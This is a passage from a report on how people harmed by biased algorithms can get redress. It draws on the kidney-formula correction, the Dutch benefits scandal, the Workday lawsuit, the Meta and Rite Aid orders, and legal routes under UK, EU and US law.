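These rulings were based on the wording of the complaint, the time limit and legal immunity. The American courts never held a trial on whether Facebook's ranking contributed to the violence. The time limit is a particular problem for anyone harmed by an algorithm. Dawn's *Rohingya refugees sue Facebook for $150bn over Myanmar violence* reports that the plaintiff fled Myanmar after the army detained her father in 2012, and that her complaint drew on claims by Frances Haugen, a former employee who leaked internal Facebook documents only in 2021.

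Facebook had already come close to admitting fault. About three years before the lawsuit, a report it had commissioned concluded that the company hadn't done enough to prevent the harm. An admission can be part of a remedy, but this brought the refugees no money, and Facebook had made no decision about them that it could reverse.

### Four conditions for redress

The three cases differ in four conditions that make redress possible. The last column shows how a typical chatbot compares.

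| | Kidney patients | Dutch parents | Rohingya refugees | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of what happened | Usually, in laboratory files | Incomplete | Mostly in Meta's hands | Often private or deleted |
| Identifiable victims | Yes, if they reached the list | Yes, if they applied | As a group, but hard to link one by one | Rarely |
| A way to recompute the outcome | Yes, leave race out of the formula | Not reliably, hence the flat sum | No | Rarely |
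| A body that pays | The transplant system, in waiting time | The state | None in the American case | Usually unclear |

A hiring tool can meet the first three conditions if the employer keeps the recordings. If Ngozi's employer runs 1,000 rejected applicants' answers through a better speech recogniser and 60 of the applicants now pass, it can contact those 60. It can't do this if it deleted the recordings to protect applicants' privacy. A reasonable compromise is to keep them for a fixed period, with access restricted to appeals and audits.

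Recomputing also requires agreement on what the right result would have been. The kidney programmes only had to leave out one factor. At pymetrics, the hiring platform, an engineer could correct the models in several ways, and each corrected version would probably recommend different people.

Whether people are compensated depends most on who would have to pay. The Dutch state has shown that a willing payer can compensate people despite bad records if it accepts some mistaken payments. Even perfect records would not have helped the Rohingya plaintiffs, because Meta refused to pay and the courts would not force it to.

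### Why chatbot users rarely get redress

Suppose the user in Lagos takes the job abroad on a chatbot's advice, and learns years later that such models tend to favor careers. To get redress, she would need to find the conversation, show that a fairer model would have answered differently, and show that the advice changed her mind. The developer may have retired the model by then. Even if the model is still available, running it again could produce a different answer, because chatbot output is usually partly random. If she proved her case, the developer and the company that deployed the chatbot could still blame each other.

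Redress is more realistic when a chatbot or translation tool produces a definite error in a document that someone keeps. *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* quotes a Rest of World article by Rina Chandran about machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. One tool translated "you have been given intravenous antibiotics" as "you have been given intravenous insecticides". A patient who refused treatment because of this error could show a doctor the text, the correct translation and the result. But in the same article, Elizabeth Orembo of the think tank Research ICT Africa says big technology firms give little attention to whether affected communities can seek a remedy.

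Representational harm is the hardest to repair, because there may be no decision to reopen and no loss to calculate. When GPT-4 marked features of Nigerian English as errors, it demeaned a variety of English that millions of people speak, though very few of them saw the ratings. Paying every speaker a few pence would be absurd, and paying only those who saw the ratings would not address the insult to the whole group.

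An apology, a public correction and a promise not to repeat the harm suit this kind of injury better than money. Google apologized to Jacky Alciné and blocked the "gorilla" label, which is more than most companies do. But an apology takes little effort, and people have no reason to believe a promise they can't check. A developer that has demeaned Nigerian English could publish the faulty ratings, explain what caused them, and let Nigerian linguists test the next version before its release.

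### Repairing harm to a group

An institution that can't identify the individuals it harmed can still offer something to their group. The best-known proposal of this kind is Davis, Williams and Yang's *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021). They argue that most work on fair algorithms tries to make systems neutral, but that a neutral system will tend to preserve inequality because its data come from an unequal society. They want developers to build and judge systems by whether they undo allocative and representational harm to marginalised groups, and to scrap systems when necessary.

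For Ngozi's employer, a neutral repair would be a speech recogniser that works equally well for every accent. A reparative employer might also spend the next two years inviting extra Nigerian applicants to interview, to make up for those the tool turned away.

Khazanchi calls the kidney policy "reparative" too, but it is much narrower. OPTN restored waiting time only to patients with a test result showing that the old formula had delayed them. Davis, Williams and Yang would not require such individual proof for redress.

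The proposal has several problems:

- **It can help the wrong people.** An extra interview for a new Nigerian applicant does nothing for Ngozi, who may have left the country or stopped applying.
- **Other applicants bear the cost.** The number of transplants grew while Black patients regained their places. An employer with one vacancy can't divide it, so another candidate who did nothing wrong may lose the job.
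- **Someone has to decide who belongs.** When OPTN consulted the public on its rules for confirming patients' race, some people worried about excluding patients of mixed background. Accent is harder still, since many people speak one way at home and another at work.
- **It requires sensitive data.** A company can't repair harm to a group without recording who is in it, and many people would rather it didn't know. But refusing to collect the data has a cost too. The kidney researchers warned that ending the collection of race and ethnicity data could erase decades of progress, according to Lapid.

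A fair objection to requiring individual proof is that it rewards institutions for keeping bad records. If a rule compensates only proven victims, an employer that has deleted every recording pays nothing. This is a strong argument for making the institution pay, but a weaker one for adjusting individual decisions, because the burden then falls on other applicants and not on the employer.

A fund avoids most of these problems. The vendor of Ngozi's tool could pay for interview coaching, legal advice or a free transcription service for speakers of West African English. Nobody would lose a job, and anyone who found the service useful could use it without having to prove they have a particular accent. The education project that Meta declined would have worked the same way. Its cost was tiny compared with $150 billion, and nobody would have had to trace a particular post to a particular injury.

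The harmed group has to control which project is funded, or the money may end up serving the company. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights wants rights holders to be central to remedies. If a vendor pays for 500 hours of Nigerian speech and uses the recordings to improve the product it sells, it has made an investment, even if the product gets better for Nigerians. The vendor should fund something it wouldn't have bought anyway.

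### Notice, appeal and re-decision

National schemes and large funds are rare. Most people will get redress only if they find out that a tool judged them, can ask for a review, and receive a new decision in time for it to help them.

Notice is where this usually breaks down. Ngozi's rejection email probably said that other candidates were stronger. The kidney network offers a better example. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, sets out three notices that an OPTN committee proposed for every programme, and an employer could easily copy them:

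| Notice | Kidney patient | Job applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Education | A correction exists for people whom the old formula delayed | Software transcribes and scores your answers, and you can ask for a review |
| Eligibility | We did or didn't find the records, and did or didn't send a request for you | We did or didn't find a fault in your transcript |
| Outcome | OPTN did or didn't change your waiting time | Your new score and the decision |

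The eligibility notice is the most unusual. The committee also proposed that programmes pass on OPTN's decision within ten business days of receiving it. A patient who learns that the hospital found no old test result may be able to get one from a former doctor. Similarly, an applicant who could read the transcript would see at once that the software had turned her answers into nonsense.

People must ask for an appeal, and the Dutch figures suggest how many mistakes an institution can miss if it waits for complaints. Every parent who applied received a full assessment, including those who had failed the quick first check, and these assessments found 14,805 more victims. Almost 14,000 parents then objected to a rejection, but by March 2026 only 92 had won recognition that way. The comparison overstates the advantage of automatic review, because that review came first and caught the easier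 mistakes, and because thousands of objections were still open or had ended in a settlement. Even so, the difference is large enough that an employer who discovers a fault in its recogniser should rescore everyone affected, whether or not they have complained.

The new decision also has to be a genuine reassessment, so the reviewer should know Nigerian English, hear Ngozi's recording before seeing her score, and have the power to change the result.

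Remedies should come quickly because some losses become permanent. The Dutch committee that advises on objections took 21 weeks on average, although the law normally allows 12 weeks for the whole decision. Some parents in the scandal also lost custody of their children, and for those families €30,000 is a poor substitute for a new decision. The government had promised to review all the files on those removals, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that it would not do so for now.

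A job vacancy may last only a few weeks. An employer could keep one interview place free until the deadline for appeals has passed, which would take an hour or two of its time. If the fault is discovered after someone else has started work, the employer can't fairly dismiss that person, but it can guarantee Ngozi an interview for the next similar job and pay her for the chance she lost.

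## Who can compel a remedy?

The employer may refuse to offer Ngozi an interview, or even to tell her that software scored her answers. She then needs a court or regulator with power over the employer or the vendor. She also needs a law that one of them has broken, but much cultural bias is legal.

### Culture is seldom a protected ground

Discrimination law bans unequal treatment only on listed grounds, and most lists leave out culture. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Britain's Equality Act 2010 defines race to include colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins. The EU's Race Equality Directive covers racial or ethnic origin but not nationality. South Africa's constitution is an exception because it lists both culture and language.

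A claimant usually has to present cultural bias as something else:

| Bias | Most likely ground | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool mishears a Nigerian accent | National or ethnic origin | Good |
| A British bank's assistant mishears Scottish customers | National origin | Good in Britain |
| A model marks down African American Vernacular English | Race | Fair, if the claimant can link the dialect to race |
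| A council's assistant doesn't understand Derby dialect | None | Very poor |
| A chatbot puts career before family | Religion or ethnic origin, at best | Very poor, as there is rarely a decision or a provable loss |

The Scottish customers have a ground for a claim because a Scottish court accepted in *BBC Scotland v Souster* (2001) that the English and the Scots have different national origins. People in Derby share only a region, so they have no legal remedy for a very similar fault. EU law is stricter on origin. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that country of birth doesn't establish ethnic origin by itself, so a claimant there would also want evidence about language, ancestry and traditions.

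### How an accent claim would run in Britain

Ngozi would probably claim indirect discrimination, which means that a rule applies to everyone but puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Her case would have four parts:

1. **The rule.** The employer rejects anyone who scores below 60.
2. **The group.** Suppose 60 of 200 applicants of Nigerian origin pass (30%), compared with 400 of the 800 others (50%).
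3. **Her own loss.** She would have passed if the transcript had been accurate.
4. **No justification.** The employer will say that it needs a quick way to sift 1,000 applications. That defence is weak if a better speech recogniser costs about the same.

In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants need to prove a disadvantage but not the reason for it. The case concerned a civil service test that Black and minority ethnic candidates failed more often for unknown reasons. The ruling helps anyone challenging a model whose workings nobody outside the company can see, because they don't have to explain why it fails.

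The second step is the hard one because the employer holds the figures and may never have recorded anyone's origin. Employers may also argue that the job needs clear speech. An American appeals court accepted that argument in *Fragante v Honolulu* (1989), which concerned a Filipino applicant for a clerk's job dealing with the public. The argument wouldn't help an employer whose staff could understand Ngozi well when its software couldn't.

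If a Nigerian job applicant in Britain wins a claim over a hiring tool that misheard her, an employment tribunal can award her money and recommend steps to reduce the harm to her. Since 2015 it hasn't been able to recommend changes for the benefit of other people. The tool could therefore go on mishearing the next Nigerian applicant until that person sues too, unless Britain's equality regulator takes up the matter.

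Public bodies have a further duty to consider equality before they act. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against a police force that had never checked whether its live facial recognition was biased by race or sex. The court held that the vendor's secrecy about its training data didn't excuse the police from checking. The ruling applies directly to a council that buys a speech recogniser, at least for accents linked to national or ethnic origin. The duty requires a public body to investigate, but not to reach any particular result.

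### The EU's AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include tools for screening job applicants. Those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published a week before that date, postponed them. The duties for employment tools now start on 2 December 2027, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

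| Article | What it offers | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 4a | Permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias | Yes |
| 20 | A duty to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a faulty high-risk system | No |
| 77 | Access to official documentation for equality bodies | Yes, but most of it isn't due yet |
| 85 | A right to complain to a regulator | Yes |
| 86 | A right to an explanation of a decision | Unclear |
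| 110 | Collective actions by consumer organisations | Yes |

The European Commission's *Article 20* comes closest to compelling a repair. It says a provider (the Act's word for a developer or vendor) that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must "immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*, this duty starts in December 2027 for tools like Ngozi's and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers that fail in their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the text of the Act in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The fine doesn't go to the people harmed, but regulators must consider what the company did to reduce their losses, so compensating them could lower the fine.

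Even in 2027, the Act will not cover many existing tools. It will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives vendors a reason not to fix bias. A company that sells a biased interview tool in November 2027 can stay outside the rules by leaving it unchanged, while a thorough redesign to remove the bias could make the tool subject to all of them.

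Everyone already has the right to complain, though it is weak. A regulator must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act doesn't promise the person complaining a decision or any money. The European Commission's *Recital 170* assumes that other laws already provide effective remedies.

An explanation could be more useful. The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles people seriously affected by a decision to learn its main elements and what part a high-risk system played in it. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge an unfair decision without this information. The article took effect in August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An employer could argue that it owes no explanation before then, and the amended Act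 doesn't settle the point.

Collective actions have been possible since 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They would suit a bank's customers better than job applicants, who aren't usually consumers.

A chatbot's default values fall almost entirely outside these rules, because ordinary advice isn't a high-risk use. The Commission's AI Office now supervises systems such as ChatGPT, where one company makes both the model and the product. It can inspect premises, order a company to keep its data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. But few of the duties it can enforce concern culture. One exception is the rule that training data for high-risk tools must take account of the geographical and behavioural setting in which the tool will be used. That rule could help a Derby dialect speaker who has no protected ground to rely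 on, but it too won't apply until December 2027.

### Sensitive data to correct bias

To find out whether a tool fails Nigerian applicants, a company has to know who they are, and EU law restricts the use of data about ethnic origin, religion and health. The Omnibus widened an existing exception. It used to cover only providers of high-risk systems, and Article 4a extends it to deployers and to other AI systems and models. The conditions are strict:

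- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
- The company limits re-use and access, and hides people's identities where it can.
- Nobody outside the company sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- It records why it needed the data.

The EU's data protection authorities had asked for this kind of restraint in a joint opinion in January 2026, National Law Review reported. But two of the conditions make good testing harder. Ten banks couldn't easily pool sensitive records to share the cost of an audit, and a company that deletes its data after a fix will have to collect more to check the next update. For systems that aren't high-risk, Article 4a also permits this use of sensitive data without requiring it, so a chatbot developer can choose not to test for bias.

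### Older EU laws may do more

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see their personal data and have errors corrected. A transcript that turns an applicant's answers into nonsense is inaccurate personal data, so someone in Ngozi's position in Dublin could demand a copy and a correction without proving discrimination or linking the error to a protected ground.

The GDPR also restricts decisions made entirely by software. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An interview score that determines which applicants an employer considers looks similar. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. People can also claim compensation, but they must prove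 that a breach of the GDPR caused them damage.

Under equality law, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no automatic right to information about the successful one, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything could count against the employer. In *Feryn* (2008), the court accepted that a national equality body could bring a case without an identifiable victim. A body with that power could challenge a biased tool before any applicant knew about it.

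New product liability rules will do much less. They apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software, including AI, as a product. They cover only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under the directive's recitals, discrimination and purely financial loss don't trigger liability by themselves. Ngozi's lost interview would not qualify, but a patient injured after a translation tool turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" might have a claim if the tool was defective and caused the injury.

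Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU's AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes while buying time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* notes that the bodies writing the technical standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one standard had appeared by October 2026. Companies can fairly complain that their duties are still not fully defined, but the delay also harms applicants rejected in the meantime.

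### Disparate impact in the United States

Vendors rarely set out to disadvantage people with particular accents, so the most useful American theory is disparate impact, which doesn't require intent. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. If a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, the employer must show that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. In the invented figures for Ngozi's employer, the Nigerian pass rate is 60% of the others' rate, well below the four-fifths guideline.

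In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases as low a priority as the law allows. The agency that handles employment discrimination then moved to close complaints that rested on disparate impact alone, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Workers and applicants can still sue under the 1991 law, but they have lost the help of an agency that could demand a company's records at public expense.

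The most important private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued the software company in 2023, alleging that its screening algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that the algorithm kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him. Workday denies discrimination.

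Workday was not the employer, which would normally have been a strong defence. But in 2024 the judge allowed the case to proceed on the theory that a vendor acts as the employers' agent when it screens applicants for them. In 2025 she let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective age discrimination claim. In June 2026 Workday lost another attempt to have claims dismissed (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims by then included disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply. The judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose the California company to the laws of every other state and country instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit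 May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. The case concerns race, age and disability, but the agency theory would apply equally to a vendor whose speech recogniser mistranscribes people with Nigerian accents. This matters for a systemic remedy because one judgment against a vendor could change the tool for all its clients.

### Government policy against correction

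Federal policy now discourages some kinds of bias correction. The July 2025 purchasing order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, objects to models that manipulate "racial or sexual representation" or build in ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Contracts under the order must require the vendor to pay for shutting a model down if an agency cancels because the vendor broke the rules. The order doesn't bind private customers, but a developer that sells the same model to everyone may change it for them too.

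Many remedies for cultural bias should comply with the order. It calls for historical accuracy, so teaching a model correct facts about Ethiopia fits it well. It also allows value judgements that the user requests or can readily see, so cultural prompting and a visible country setting could comply too. A hidden instruction to diversify every picture, or to give family more weight in career advice, would be much more likely to violate it.

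Colorado took the opposite approach with a 2024 law that required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending. The protected grounds included limited proficiency in English, which is unusually close to cultural bias. But only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, and in 2025 legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. In an executive order of December 2025, the president objected that the law might force models to give false results, and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 Colorado moved to replace the law with narrower duties from January 2027, mainly notice, explanation and human review, so the original duty of care is not a reliable basis for a remedy.

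### Two orders that changed the technology

Both of the best American precedents came from federal agencies, and both mainly concern race.

In 2022 the Justice Department settled a housing discrimination case against Meta. The department alleged that Meta's software used characteristics such as race and sex to decide who saw housing advertisements, even when the advertiser hadn't asked it to. Meta agreed to drop a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's existing customers and to build a system that compares the people who could have seen an advertisement with those who did.

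Suppose the eligible audience is 60% white, 25% Black and 15% Hispanic, but the people who see the advertisement are 72%, 16% and 12%. Meta would have to replace 12% of the viewers to match the eligible audience, so the variance is 12%. The settlement required a variance of no more than 10% by the end of 2023 for most housing advertisements:

| Characteristic | Share of advertisements that had to meet the limit |
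|---|---|
| Sex | 91.7% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 81.0% |

An outside reviewer checked the results, and the court kept oversight until June 2026. Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, but this was a trivial sum for the company and mattered far less than the engineering. A similar order could cap the gap in word error rate between accents. This would be easier to measure than a racial gap, since Meta had to estimate its users' race from names and locations.

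But the target measured only the gap. Imana and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found that Meta's system did reduce variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. They also note that the settlement would have let Meta shrink the gap by showing fewer housing advertisements to the favoured group. An order about accents should therefore also forbid any increase in any group's error rate, because a vendor could otherwise comply by making its speech recogniser worse for Londoners.

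The second order concerned Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, that these were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian areas, and that staff had searched an 11-year-old girl because of one. In December 2023 Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for security. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms built from them, and tell any recipients to do the same.

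Deletion stops a company from profiting from data it should never have collected or used. It would suit a recogniser trained on recordings obtained under false pretences. It is a poor remedy for an accent gap, because deleting the bank's assistant would not make Scottish customers any better understood and might make everyone wait longer. Deletion also paid nothing to the shoppers whom staff had wrongly accused.

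### What each route can deliver

| Route | Changed model | Deleted or withdrawn model | Money for the person harmed | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British equality claim | Rarely | No | Yes | Through the court case |
| EU AI Act | From December 2027, for high-risk tools | From December 2027 | No | An explanation, eventually |
| GDPR | Sometimes, by order | Possible, by order | Yes, for proven damage | Yes, now |
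| EU product liability | No | No | Yes, for injury but not discrimination | Through the court case |
| US disparate impact claim | Yes, by court order or settlement | Unlikely | Mostly lost pay | Through the court case |
| US agency order | Yes, as with Meta | Yes, as with Rite Aid | Neither case paid victims | Reports to the agency or court |

Ngozi would do best to use data protection law to get her transcript, then use the transcript in an equality claim for money. Neither step would fix the tool for anyone else. Fixing it for everyone would take a regulator or a case large enough to make the vendor settle.

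### Should the law compel correction?

The case for compulsion rests on how companies and public bodies behave without it. British police had a fairer threshold and gave it up when it produced fewer leads. Minority groups may be too small to matter commercially, so a vendor can lose all its Welsh-speaking customers with little effect on its revenue. The owners of the records that show whether a bias exists have a strong incentive to withhold them, and only a court or regulator can force disclosure.

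Opponents rightly point out that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, and that a numerical target encourages companies to meet the number rather than fix the bias, as the Meta settlement shows. Correcting bias can itself be unlawful discrimination. Since 1991, US law has banned employers from adjusting test scores by race or national origin, so if Ngozi's employer were in Chicago, it couldn't add ten points to Nigerian applicants' scores. It could lawfully install a recogniser that recognises their speech accurately, because that applies the same standard to everyone and measures applicants more accurately.

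The most serious objection to government-ordered remedies is that they give governments power over a chatbot's values, and a government that can order a chatbot to be less Western can also order it to be more patriotic. In the United States, an order to change a chatbot's opinions would probably also face a free speech challenge.

These objections are much weaker for accent bias, because a court can order a vendor to close a gap in error rates between accents without taking a view on culture. For the cultural values built into a model's defaults, it would be better to require developers to publish those defaults and let users change them.
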